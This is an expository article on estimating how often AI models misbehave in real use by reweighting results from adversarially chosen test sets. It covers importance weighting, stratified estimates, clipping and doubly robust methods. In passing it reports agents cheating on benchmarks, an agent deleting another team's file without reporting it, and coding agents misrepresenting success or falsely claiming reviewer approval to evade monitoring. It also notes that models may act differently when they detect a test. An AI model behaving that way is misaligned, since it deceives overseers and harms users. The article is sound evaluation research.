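# Reweighting AI misbehavior rates from adversarially selected test sets to natural deployment traffic

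## Misbehavior rates and the prompts they are measured on

Before releasing a language model, AI developers test it for misbehavior, meaning outputs or actions that a fixed grading rule counts as failures. These may include deceiving the user, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them), reward hacking (taking a shortcut to a good score instead of doing the task) or producing content that the developer's policy disallows. Developers publish the results as percentages, usually in a system card, the safety document released with a model. Many of the test prompts were chosen because somebody expected a model to fail on them, so the percentages don't measure how often users encounter misbehavior. To estimate that frequency, an analyst can reweight the results by weighting each test prompt, or group of prompts, in proportion to how often it occurs in real use and then recalculating the average.

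A model's misbehavior rate can be far higher on test prompts than in real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Thinking gave unsafe answers to 14.5% of a set of test prompts on violence. It also reports that in ChatGPT traffic, the same model gave unsafe answers of that kind in 11.3 of every 100,000 turns, where a turn is one reply by the model. The test rate is about 1,300 times the traffic rate. Both rates are correct. The test set consists of what OpenAI calls challenging prompts, which are conversations from real use of a released model that had already led a model to misbehave.

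### Two averages of the same function

Write x for a context, which is everything the model has to work from when it produces a reply: the user's message, the earlier turns, any instructions from the developer, the output of any tools. Models sample their replies at random, so the same context can bring a good reply on one run and a bad one on the next. The conditional rate m(x) is the probability that the model misbehaves given x. The test distribution Q(x) is the share of the evaluation set that x makes up, and the deployment distribution P(x) is its share of real use, over a stated period and in a stated product. Then:

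raw rate = Σ Q(x) m(x)

natural rate = Σ P(x) m(x)

If a test set has n prompts that count equally, Q(x) is 1/n for each prompt and the raw rate is the average of m over the set. An evaluator who runs each prompt once sees only passes and failures, and the share of failures estimates that average.

The function m is the same in both lines. That is an assumption, and it fails if a model recognizes a test and behaves differently because of it. Where it holds, the whole distance between 14.5% and 11.3 per 100,000 comes from the weights:

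raw rate − natural rate = Σ [Q(x) − P(x)] m(x)

An unbalanced test set can therefore still give the right rate. A set with far too many French prompts does so if the model fails as often in French as in other languages. The measured rate is too high when the test set overrepresents contexts with a high m(x), as adversarially selected sets are designed to do.

A trigger is a feature of the context that makes a given misbehavior more likely. User pushback is a trigger for sycophancy, and an impossible task is a trigger for reward hacking. Suppose GPT-5.1 failed on 14.5% of the turns that resemble the challenging prompts on violence, and never on any other turn. Given its failure rate in production, about 78 in every 100,000 production turns would then have to resemble those prompts. Easier turns presumably cause some failures too, so 78 is an upper limit.

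### What a rate is a rate of

The same behavior has a different failure rate when measured per turn, per conversation or per user. If 11.3 turns in 100,000 go wrong and every conversation has ten turns, then at most 113 conversations in 100,000 contain a failure, and fewer if some conversations contain several. If failures fell at random, a user who receives 1,000 replies in a year would have about an 11% chance of seeing at least one, but they don't fall at random, because most people never bring up violence.

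Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, shows how strongly failures cluster. Gray Swan, an AI security company, also runs competitions in which members of the public try to make models break their rules. It counts each message to a model as an attempt, and 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded. Of the 4,508 participants, 1,179 (26%) succeeded at least once. The average participant made more than 1,200 attempts, so if successes had been spread evenly, practically everyone would have had one. Some participants are much better at this than others, and some probably made very few attempts, so the 26% cannot be calculated from the 2.8%.

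The choice of unit matters even more for agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, because one run can contain hundreds of actions. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses an automated monitor that labels both whole runs and single actions for cheating. The unit can also vary within one document, as in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). Its standard tests grade only the final reply of a conversation, while its tests with simulated users grade every reply and report the share that comply.

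A natural rate also needs a description of the traffic it covers. The production figures of Williams and colleagues cover ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve models. They exclude business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, and developers using the model through OpenAI's programming interface. A product built on that interface has a different P, and so a different natural rate, even with the same model.

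Measured misbehavior rates also depend on the grader, the person or model that decides whether an output counts as misbehavior. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking as the grader and treat their rates as outputs of a fixed measuring procedure that may be imperfect. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly warns that its counts of agents cheating on benchmarks reflect what its transcript-review tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model. A grader that misses a fifth of all failures lowers both the raw and natural rates by a fifth, but false positives inflate the natural rate proportionally far more. Wrongly flagging one good reply in 10,000 adds less than a hundredth of a percentage point to a raw rate of 14.5%, but it adds 10 per 100,000 to a natural rate of 11.3 per 100,000, nearly doubling it.

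### How a test set comes to differ from traffic

People write some test scenarios by hand, imagining situations in which a model might fail, often without knowing how common those situations are. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, for example, consists of multi-step tasks in which an agent can skip a verification step, infer the answer from stray metadata or tamper with the evaluation function. Thirteen models took such shortcuts at rates from 0% to 13.9%. These rates apply to tasks that have a shortcut, and they don't measure how many real tasks have one.

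Other scenarios are found by search. A program, a model or a person produces variants until one causes a failure, so the outcome depends on how long the search runs as well as on the model. If each variant has a 1% chance of causing a failure, 100 variants produce at least one failure 63% of the time, and 500 variants do so more than 99% of the time. OpenAI tests GPT-5.4 against jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules) with attackers that adapt and escalate over a conversation, and it reports a worst-case score. Because this score is a maximum rather than an average, it cannot be reweighted unless the evaluator also kept the results of the individual attempts.

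Selecting prompts by topic distorts the measured rate less. Even a random sample of conversations about violence gives only the failure rate per violence-related turn. The rate per turn across all traffic is that rate multiplied by the share of turns that are violence-related, plus a contribution from failures that arise where nobody expected the topic. Selecting by severity has a less predictable effect. It keeps the cases in which a failure would do the most harm, and a model may fail on those more often than on mild ones, or less often if its developer trained it hard on them.

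Test sets can also understate misbehavior rates. OpenAI's tests for prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a tool's output, come from the same data the company used for training. GPT-5.4 resisted 99.8% of the attacks through connectors and 97.8% of those through function calls, but it would probably do worse against new kinds of attacks. It also failed none of the challenging prompts on extremism, yet in production it gave unsafe answers of that type in 4.6 of every 100,000 turns.

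Adversarially selected test sets are still useful for the purposes people build them for. They make failures easier to find. At a rate of 14.5%, a tester finds a failure about once every seven prompts, compared with about once every 8,850 turns at 11.3 per 100,000. They also make models easier to compare. If a new model fails half as often as the old one, the difference reaches two standard errors with about 150 prompts per model in the test set, but takes about 210,000 turns per model in traffic. And they let a developer see what the model does in situations that are rare but serious. Williams and colleagues argue for testing on representative traffic but still want stress tests alongside it, because a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will most likely not turn up in a sample of one million.

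However, the comparison of models holds only for the mix of prompts in the set. A model can be better on average over Q but worse on average over P, and one common way of choosing prompts makes a false improvement likely.

### Prompts kept because an earlier model failed on them

OpenAI built its challenging prompts around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses, because models had scored nearly perfectly on an older set. It warns that error rates on these prompts do not represent average production traffic. Choosing prompts by past failure also has a statistical side effect that choosing them by topic does not.

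A model that failed on a prompt once may not fail on it again. Some of the prompts it failed on have a high misbehavior rate m(x), while others have a low m(x) and the model happened to sample a bad reply. When the developer runs the same model on the same prompts a second time, the model passes on most of the low-m(x) prompts, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean.

The size of the effect follows from the definitions. Suppose a developer runs an old model once on every context in a large sample of traffic and keeps the failures. A context then enters the test set with a probability proportional to P(x) m_old(x), and the expected failure rate of the same model on a retest is:

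retest rate = Σ P(x) m_old(x)² / Σ P(x) m_old(x) = μ_old + Var(m_old) / μ_old

Here μ_old is the old model's natural rate and Var(m_old) is the variance of its conditional rate, m_old, across traffic. By construction, the kept prompts all failed on the first run. Their failure rate on the retest is below 100%, unless every context is certain to pass or certain to fail, and above the natural rate, unless m_old is the same across all traffic.

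In a hypothetical sample of a million turns, the old model fails half the time on 100 turns, one time in 200 on another 10,000, and never on the rest. The first two groups yield about 50 failures each, so the natural rate is 10 per 100,000, and the developer keeps the roughly 100 prompts that failed. If the developer retests the same model on those prompts, the 50 from the first group give 25 failures on average and the 50 from the second give 0.25. The measured failure rate therefore drops from 100% to about 25%.

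Suppose the developer tests a new model on the set. Its expected score is μ_new + Cov(m_old, m_new) / μ_old, where the covariance measures how much the two models tend to fail on the same turns. Let the new model also fail on 10 per 100,000 turns in traffic. It behaves like the old model on the 10,000 easier turns and on 50 of the 100 hard ones. It never fails on the other 50 hard turns, but it fails half the time on 50 turns where the old model never failed. About 25 of the shared hard turns are in the set, so the new model scores about 13%. A reader comparing this with the old model's 25% might conclude that the new model has halved the problem. Users would see no improvement, because the set contains only turns on which the old model failed and so omits the 50 turns where only the new model fails.

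The example reflects a general result. When two models have the same natural rate and the same variance of m, the covariance between their values of m cannot exceed that variance, so the model whose failures supplied the prompts never has the better expected score.

Rerunning the old model partly fixes this. OpenAI reran the latest versions of earlier models to get their scores for its card. A rerun removes the fall from 100% to 25% from the comparison, but not the fall from 25% to 13%. To remove that as well, a developer could select prompts on which a model outside the comparison failed, or draw equally on the failures of both models. How much this affects OpenAI's comparisons depends on which models supplied the prompts. The comparison is fairer when both models are newer than the prompt set.

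The effect is larger if the grader wrongly flagged some good replies, because those prompts also enter the set and mostly pass later. Developers also add to the effect when they try to fix the failures they collect, as they usually do, because this can lower m(x) more on the collected prompts than elsewhere. Every challenging prompt had led some model to misbehave, and GPT-5.1 failed on 14.5% of those on violence. All of these factors affect that score, so we can't tell from it alone how much of the difference is due to progress and how much to chance.

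OpenAI converts one score of this type. Its bias test uses more than 600 prompts that drew high rates of bias from GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, and that OpenAI meant to be about ten times as difficult as standard traffic. The company divides the result by ten and reports 0.0088 for GPT-5.4. This is the crudest form of reweighting because it applies one constant to all prompts and all models. If the factor of ten comes from GPT-4o-mini's behavior, it is probably too large for a newer model with different weaknesses, in which case dividing by it understates the newer model's bias in use. Constants also do not carry over between topics. For GPT-5.1, the ratio of test rate to production rate was about 1,300 on violence and about 125 on sexual content.

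### Cheating agents in Gray Swan's tests

Gray Swan's reward-hacking benchmark gives agents what the company describes as ordinary tasks and counts the runs in which they cheat. The score is the mean over 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. The December 2026 results cover 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, at the high end of the range. One agent that had to free space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

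A mean over 25 scenarios gives each a weight of 1/25, and these weights are the test's Q. In real use, the weights depend on how often each scenario comes up in users' tasks. Astra's 0.8% could come from cheating in 0.8% of runs in every scenario, or from cheating in 20% of runs in one scenario and in none elsewhere. In the first case, the weights hardly matter. In the second, assuming the agent cheats in no other situation, the natural rate is 2 per 100,000 tasks if that scenario makes up one in 10,000 tasks, and 10% if it makes up half of them.

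Gemini 3.8 Flash's mean of 62.8% requires cheating in at least 16 of the 25 scenarios, so no single scenario can account for it. The model could still never cheat in the other nine, and a customer whose work resembled those nine would see no cheating. For most mixes of tasks, Astra is very likely still the more honest of the two. But neither percentage estimates how often an agent cheats at work, because the score doesn't measure how often such situations come up.

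The natural rate may also be higher than the rate from a test of this kind. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organization Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% of the sessions contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring, for instance by falsely claiming that a reviewer had approved its work. Both figures are higher than Astra's 0.8% in Gray Swan's scenarios, which were meant to catch it cheating. The results do not contradict each other, because the two studies differ in the models, the behaviors and the unit of measurement.

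## Weighting each test prompt by how common it is in real use

An evaluator with results only for prompts from the test distribution Q can estimate the average of m(x) over the deployment distribution P by weighting each result. Statisticians call this importance weighting.

Some forecasts of failures in deployment omit this weighting. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) runs each model 100 times on each of 90 prompts, averages the prompts' failure rates with equal weight, and multiplies the average by the number of queries a deployed model receives. Google's Gemma failed to refuse in 14.14% of its replies, so the method predicts about 141,000 such replies per million queries. That forecast is right only if real queries cause failures at the same average rate as the 90 prompts.

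### The weighted estimate

To turn the natural rate into an average over test prompts, multiply and divide each term by Q(x):

natural rate = Σ P(x) m(x) = Σ Q(x) [P(x)/Q(x)] m(x)

The ratio in brackets is the importance weight, w(x). A prompt that is twice as common in traffic as in the test has a weight of 2, and a prompt that never occurs in traffic has a weight of 0 and drops out. The evaluator runs the model on n test prompts, records y = 1 for a failure and y = 0 for a pass, and computes:

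weighted estimate = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) yᵢ

A hypothetical test has 1,000 prompts of three types. Ordinary prompts make up nearly all traffic but a tenth of the test. Provocative prompts are very rare in traffic but make up most of the test. Borderline prompts are in between.

| Type | Share of traffic (P) | Share of test (Q) | Failure rate (m) | Weight (P/Q) | Expected failures in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
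| Ordinary | 98.9% | 10% | 0.02% | 9.89 | 0.02 |
| Borderline | 1% | 30% | 2% | 0.033 | 6 |
| Provocative | 0.1% | 60% | 30% | 0.0017 | 180 |

The model fails on about 186 of the 1,000 prompts, so the expected raw rate is 18.6%. After weighting, the 180 failures on provocative prompts count as 0.3 failures, the six on borderline prompts as 0.2, and the expected 0.02 on ordinary prompts as 0.2. The weighted total is 0.7 failures per 1,000 prompts, a natural rate of about 0.07%. The raw rate is about 270 times as high. Although the model almost never fails on an ordinary prompt, these prompts account for more than a quarter of the failures in real use.

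Weighting can also raise an estimate. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes a system that is reliable near the points it has learned and less reliable in the gaps between them. A benchmark that samples every gap once gives short and long gaps equal weight, but users land more often in long gaps, where errors are larger. In the paper's baseline case, the average squared error users encounter is twice the benchmark's. The paper proposes weighting each domain of a benchmark by how much users are exposed to it.

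Many analysts divide by the sum of the weights instead of by n, which gives the self-normalized form:

self-normalized estimate = Σ w(xᵢ) yᵢ / Σ w(xᵢ)

The average weight over Q is 1, because Σ Q(x) w(x) = Σ P(x) = 1. In the example, the weights add up to exactly 1,000, so both forms give the same answer. The two forms differ if the evaluator draws the prompts at random and gets, say, 110 ordinary ones. The weights then add up to about 1,099, and for a model that fails on every prompt, the first form gives a failure rate of 110%, while the self-normalized form gives 100%. The self-normalized form also cancels any constant factor in the weights, so the evaluator needs only relative frequencies. It has a small bias, which shrinks as the number of test prompts grows.

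### The loss of precision

Unequal weights make an estimate noisier. The usual measure is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted samples that would give about the same precision:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

In the example, the effective sample size is 1,000² / 9,782, or about 102. The 900 borderline and provocative prompts carry only 1.1% of the total weight, so the evaluator has little more than the 100 ordinary prompts for estimating the natural rate.

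The estimate is right on average but wrong in nearly every individual test. In 98% of tests, the model passes all 100 ordinary prompts, and the estimate comes out near 0.05%. In the other 2%, the model fails on at least one, which adds about a percentage point and makes the estimate about 15 times too high. The standard error is 0.14 percentage points, twice the true rate. Owen (2018) warns in *Monte Carlo*, a lecture on importance sampling, that the technique can make an intractable problem easy but can also give infinite variance.

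If a developer ran the model on 1,000 random turns from traffic, the estimate of the overall rate would have a standard error of 0.08 percentage points, making it more precise than the estimate from these 1,000 test prompts. The test is better for the rare types. It estimates their combined contribution at 0.05%, give or take 0.008 percentage points, whereas 1,000 random turns would contain about one provocative prompt.

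The effective sample size is only a rough guide to precision because it depends on the weights and not on which prompts fail. In the example, the weighted test is about as precise as 355 random turns, rather than the 102 given by the effective sample size, because the heavily weighted prompts almost always pass. Similarity between prompts, however, makes the test less precise. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that authors often build test sets from templates, so results within one template resemble each other. The standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (k − 1)r, where k is the number of prompts per template and r is the correlation between their results. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, which would cut 102 to about 54.

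An outside analyst also needs the result for each prompt, but developers seldom publish enough detail. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful responses on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt but reported only the number of prompts that produced harmful responses, so a reader cannot calculate the failure rate per response or weight it.

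### Support and invariance

Weighting gives the right answer under two conditions. The support condition requires Q(x) > 0 for every context with P(x) m(x) > 0, so every kind of context where failures occur in deployment must also appear in the test set. The invariance condition requires m(x) to be the same in testing and deployment. Statisticians call it covariate shift when only the mix of inputs changes and the outcome for a given input stays the same.

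Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, studied this case for fitted statistical models. In large samples, the best weight is the ratio of population density to sample density if the model has the wrong form, and equal weights are best if it has the right form.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, state the two conditions for language models that grade other models' answers. They ask whether a correction to such a judge's confidence scores, fitted on one task, still works on another, and they test this on artificial cases where they know the truth. When only the inputs shifted and the correction was too simple to fit the true relation, weighting cut the mean squared error from 0.324 to 0.256. When the correction was flexible enough, weighting made almost no difference (0.232 against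 0.231), as expected from Shimodaira's result. When they broke invariance by reversing the relation between score and correctness, the error was 0.314 without weights and 0.313 with them.

Invariance can fail if the model recognizes that it is being tested or if the context differs between the test and deployment. For example, if a product puts standing instructions before each conversation and the test omits them, the test measures a different function from the one in deployment.

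Support fails without any visible sign. Suppose a fourth type of prompt, perhaps requests in a language that the test's designers forgot, makes up 2% of traffic but only one in 100,000 prompts under Q, and the model always fails on it. A 1,000-prompt test will miss this type 99% of the time, and the natural rate will be at least 2% even if the model passes the whole test. If one such prompt does turn up, its weight of 2,000 adds 200 percentage points to the estimate in its first form.

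Kaur gives the general argument. If all failures lie in a region that contains almost none of the test distribution Q and almost all of the natural distribution P, a test drawn from Q will very probably find no failures, even though the failure rate under P can be arbitrarily close to 100%. Finding no failures on Q therefore puts no upper bound on the rate under P unless the evaluator adds an assumption that links the two distributions.

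Even with full support, the bound for traffic is looser than the bound for the test. If the model passes all 1,000 prompts in the example, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the raw rate is below 0.3%. But a model that fails on 2.95% of ordinary prompts would still have a 5% chance of passing all 100 of them, so at 95% confidence the same result is compatible with natural rates up to about 2.9%.

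### Weights from known sampling probabilities

If the evaluator drew the test prompts from a log of traffic, they can calculate each prompt's weight from its chance of selection. *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe* (Horvitz and Thompson, 1952) gives the general method, developed for surveys, for samples in which some members of a population are more likely to be selected than others.

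Montaquila and Kalton derive the weight in *Sampling from Finite Populations*. A unit has weight w if it is in the sample and 0 if it isn't. Each unit counts once in the population, so its expected weight must be 1 for the estimated total to be unbiased. If π is the unit's probability of selection, its expected weight is πw, so w = 1/π. This requires π > 0 for every unit, which is the survey version of the support condition.

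A log of a million turns might contain 989,000 ordinary turns, 10,000 borderline and 1,000 provocative. If an evaluator randomly draws 100, 300 and 600 of these respectively, the drawn turns get survey weights of 9,890, 33.3 and 1.67. These are the importance weights from the example multiplied by 1,000, the ratio of log size to sample size. Adding up the weights of the turns that failed the test estimates the number of failures in the whole log, with an expected value of about 698.

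Prompts that a developer kept because an earlier model failed on them also have a selection probability, at least in principle. If the old model ran once on every turn in a log, that probability is the model's failure rate on the turn, m_old(x), so the weight is 1/m_old(x). A turn the old model fails on half the time gets a weight of 2, and one it fails on one time in 200 gets a weight of 200.

In the earlier hypothetical, both models fail on 10 in 100,000 turns, and the new model scored about 13% on the old model's failures. These weights turn that 13% into an average estimate of 7.5 per 100,000. This is far closer to the true rate but still a quarter too low, because the set omits the turns on which only the new model fails. The developer would also have to rerun the old model hundreds of times on each of the easier prompts to estimate m_old(x).

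Hand-written prompts have no sampling probability, because nobody drew them from a population. Survey statisticians call this purposive selection, and Montaquila and Kalton credit a 1934 paper by Neyman with explaining the advantages of probability sampling over purposive selection. Prompts from an automated search have the same problem in practice, because an evaluator can rarely calculate the chance that the search ends at a particular prompt.

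### Weights from a classifier

Without sampling probabilities, an evaluator can estimate the ratio P(x)/Q(x) from a sample of test prompts and a sample of traffic. Counting exact matches won't work, because long prompts almost never recur word for word. Instead the evaluator trains a classifier to tell the two samples apart. Let c(x) be the classifier's probability that x came from traffic, and ρ the share of traffic prompts in the training data. By Bayes' rule, the odds c/(1 − c) equal ρP(x) / [(1 − ρ)Q(x)], which gives the formula that Afrin and Shihab use:

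w(x) = [(1 − ρ)/ρ] × c(x)/[1 − c(x)]

With 1,000 prompts from each source in the example, ρ is one half and the first factor is 1. The training data would contain about 989 ordinary prompts from traffic and 100 from the test, so an ordinary prompt has odds of 9.89 of coming from traffic, and this is its weight. The expected counts of provocative prompts are 1 from traffic and 600 from the test. However, more than a third of random samples of 1,000 turns contain no provocative prompts. A classifier trained on such a sample would give these prompts a weight at or near zero, which removes the largest part of the natural rate from the estimate. A traffic sample of 100,000 turns would contain about 100 provocative prompts.

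Anyone with such a sample could also run the model on it directly, so the classifier is mainly useful when running or grading the model on that much traffic costs too much, or when the people who hold the traffic can release weights but not conversations.

A classifier compares prompts through some representation, such as word counts or a numerical summary of meaning, so invariance has to hold for prompts that look alike in that representation. Adversarial selection tends to violate this condition. The test's provocative prompts may share their vocabulary with provocative prompts in traffic and still be harder, because they were selected for making a model fail. If the model fails on 30% of the provocative test prompts but only 3% of those in traffic, weighting gives an overall failure rate of 0.07% when the natural rate is about 0.04%.

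If the classifier separates test prompts from traffic very well, the two sets may overlap too little for reweighting to work. A common measure of this separation is the AUROC, the probability that the classifier scores a random traffic prompt above a random test prompt, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 if the two sets look the same and 1.0 if the classifier separates them perfectly. In the example, a classifier that distinguished the three types would have an AUROC of about 0.95 and still give exactly the right weights. At 1.0, the sets don't overlap, so the true ratio is close to zero for every test prompt and none of them can stand in for ordinary use.

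Afrin and Shihab had this problem with real text. They moved corrections between eight tasks, including mathematics, summarization and coding, and estimated weights from the words in the questions. The classifier used to tell two tasks apart had a median AUROC of 1.0. After capping and rescaling, the weights were almost all equal, with a median effective sample size of 23.9 out of 24, and the error was 0.362 with or without them. A failure like this could come from a broken invariance assumption, missing support, a poorly estimated ratio or too little data. Their method had worked in the artificial case, so they attribute the failure to missing support in that representation. But the samples were tiny, with 24 texts from one task and 16 from the other, and they did not use held-out data to fit the weights. A classifier with thousands of possible words to use could separate almost any two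 sets of that size, so the true overlap may be larger than the AUROC suggests.

Public sets of harmful requests look different from ordinary traffic. Kaur compared two of them, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On a scale where identical texts score 1, the average similarity was 0.18 to 0.19 among the benchmark prompts and about 0.06 between benchmark prompts and real queries. An average can't rule out a small overlap, which might be enough for weighting. The real queries also came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how close the benchmarks are to real attacks.

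The effective sample size of 23.9 out of 24 shows that a high value does not prove that reweighting worked. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) reports the same problem with weights on responses instead of prompts. The study estimated the quality of one system from the logged replies of another, weighting each reply by how much more likely the first system was to produce it than the second. Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample size from under 1% of the sample to over 80%, but the weighted estimates picked the better of two systems only 47% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Scoring fresh replies from each system picked the better one 94% of the time.

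The reason was poor coverage, since the logged replies seldom resembled what the other system would typically have written. Landesberg and Narayan derive a minimum standard error of σα/√(βn), where α is a region's share of the target distribution, β is its share of the sampled data, n is the sample size, and σ is the smallest standard deviation of outcomes in the region. The same algebra applies to prompts. For the ordinary prompts in the example, α is 0.989, β is 0.1, n is 1,000 and σ is about 0.014, which gives a minimum of 0.14 percentage points, nearly the entire standard error of the weighted estimate.

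### Clipping large weights

An evaluator can get below that floor by accepting some bias, usually through clipping, which replaces every weight above a chosen cap with the cap. If the cap in the example is 2, the weight of ordinary prompts falls from 9.89 to 2. Dividing by n then gives an estimate that averages 0.054%, slightly below the true rate of 0.070%. But the standard error drops from 0.14 to 0.03 percentage points, so the estimate is usually much closer to the true rate.

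Clipping affects the self-normalized form very differently because it also shrinks the sum of the weights. The other prompt types gain the share of weight that ordinary prompts lose, so the estimate rises toward the raw rate.

| Cap on the weights | Effective sample size | Average self-normalized estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 102 | 0.07% |
| 2 | 111 | 0.26% |
| 0.1 | 330 | 2.4% |
| 0.0017 (all weights equal) | 1,000 | 18.6% |

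The effective sample size increases with each row of the table while the estimate gets worse. An evaluator who tuned the cap to get a large effective sample size would end up back at the raw rate.

Other methods of limiting the weights have the same effect on a set this lopsided. One step in Landesberg and Narayan's procedure pulls all weights toward 1 until their variance is no more than a set limit, which is 1 by default. Applied directly to the weights in the example, this step would raise the effective sample size to 500 and the estimate to 12.3%. An evaluator should therefore report the estimate with several different caps and with no cap. If the estimates differ greatly, the data do not determine the natural rate.

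### Adding a model of the outcome

An evaluator can also estimate the failure rate in traffic without weights. They train a model μ(x) on the test results to predict the chance of failure from the prompt, apply it to a sample of traffic and average the predictions. This works if the predictions are accurate, and it is related to Shimodaira's finding that a model of the right form needs no weights.

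A doubly robust estimator combines the two methods. It takes the average prediction over traffic and corrects it with the weighted prediction errors on the test prompts:

estimate = average of μ(x) over traffic + average of ŵ(x) [y − μ(x)] over test prompts

Here ŵ is the estimated weight. If the predictions are right, the errors average out to zero and bad weights do no harm. If the weights are right, the second term removes whatever bias the predictions have. With large samples, the remaining error is:

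Σ Q(x) [w(x) − ŵ(x)] [μ(x) − m(x)]

The error in the doubly robust estimate is the product of the two mistakes, so it is small if either is small. Suppose that in the example the weight for provocative prompts is 50% too high and the outcome model predicts a failure rate of 20% for them instead of 30%, while everything else is correct. The weights alone give a natural rate of 0.085%, and the outcome model alone gives 0.060%. The doubly robust estimate is 0.075%, which is closer to the true 0.070% than either. But if the weight were more than twice its true value, the correction would make the estimate worse than the outcome model's own.

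Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) tested the approach on a similar problem in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*. They used ratings of conversations in which researchers had steered users toward controversial topics to estimate the average rating of conversations without such steering. GPT-5 stood in for human raters and scored helpfulness from 1 to 100. Some ratings were missing, and whether a rating was missing depended on the conversation. The unweighted average was off by 1.30 points, the weighted average by 25.49, and the doubly robust estimate by 0.46.

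Plain weighting may have failed there partly because it divides by n. If all the weights are a third too small, an average rating of 75 becomes 50, an error that self-normalizing would have removed. The better result also depended on how Guerdan and colleagues estimated the weights. They fitted the combined ratio directly instead of estimating the shift in content and the chance of a missing rating separately and dividing one by the other. With separate estimates, the doubly robust error was 0.68. In the simple case without missing ratings, fitting the ratio directly means choosing the function b that minimizes the average of b² over test data minus twice the average of b over traffic. The solution is b(x) = P(x)/Q(x).

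A doubly robust estimator put 94.1% of pairs in the right order, against 94.4% for the plain scoring of fresh replies, though Landesberg and Narayan had also expected it to do better. Where overlap was poor, the weighted correction added noise and only the outcome model improved the estimate.

A doubly robust estimate still needs invariance, and it cannot replace missing data. The outcome model learns from the same test prompts, so it has to extrapolate to parts of traffic that the test barely covers. In the example, it would have only 100 ordinary prompts to learn from, nearly always with no failures. From these, the evaluator can't tell whether the failure rate on ordinary prompts is 0.02% or 0.1%, although the higher rate would double the natural rate to 0.15%. To find out, the evaluator has to run the model on thousands more ordinary prompts.

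## Dividing traffic by trigger and weighting the groups

An evaluator with a sample of traffic can count how often users push back on an answer or ask about violence, but can't tell how often they send one particular hand-written prompt. If the evaluator sorts contexts into groups, called strata, they need each group's share of traffic instead of a weight for each prompt.

### The stratified estimate

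Sort all contexts by trigger so that each falls into exactly one stratum, and put those with no known trigger into a stratum of their own, numbered 0. Let p_k be the share of traffic in stratum k, which for a trigger is its prevalence, and m_k the average conditional rate over that traffic. Then:

natural rate = p₀m₀ + p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + …

This is exact because it only groups the terms of the sum Σ P(x) m(x). If users push back in 5% of turns, and a model wrongly gives in on 8% of those turns and is sycophantic on 0.1% of the rest, its natural rate of sycophancy is 0.4% + 0.095%, or about 0.5%.

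To reweight a test of 1,000 prompts in ten strata, an evaluator needs each stratum's share of deployment traffic. A company can publish these ten shares without releasing any conversations. The method works even for hand-written prompts, because each one still belongs to a stratum. In effect, the evaluator gives every prompt in stratum k the weight p_k/q_k, where p_k is the stratum's share of deployment traffic and q_k is its share of the test.

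The price is an assumption about what happens inside each stratum. The evaluator takes m_k from the test, so the estimate is off by:

Σ p_k × (average m over test prompts in k − average m over traffic in k)

The error disappears if the test prompts in each stratum are a random sample of that stratum's traffic, or if the model is equally likely to fail on every case in the stratum. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) therefore choose strata whose cases are similar in difficulty.

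Software engineers have long used this kind of sum, and they call the set of shares an operational profile. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, explains why counting faults can't replace the sum. In a classic study of nine large IBM products, about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, compared with 0.2 for removing one fault that causes a failure every five years.

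The shares matter more when the conditional rates differ more. Moving a fraction d of traffic from stratum A to stratum B changes the natural rate by d(m_B − m_A). *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou et al., 2025) varied the assumed share of one of two sets of reading questions from 10% to 90%. Estimated reliability stayed fairly stable for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 but changed clearly for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

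### AIR-Bench rates weighted by WildChat shares

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, tried the method on public data. They took conditional rates from a benchmark of 5,694 risky requests, which Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *AIR-Bench 2024*, built around 314 risk categories found in regulations and company policies. The shares come from a collection of about a million conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, described by Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*. For each category, Yu and colleagues multiplied the share of benchmark prompts that a model did not refuse by the category's share of WildChat. These are the results for Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2024:

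| Category | Not refused in AIR-Bench | Share of WildChat | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 17.4% | 5.93% | 1.03% |
| Violence and extremism | 15.3% | 0.79% | 0.12% |
| Hate and toxicity | 6.7% | 0.14% | 0.009% |
| Self-harm | 0% | 0.05% | 0% |

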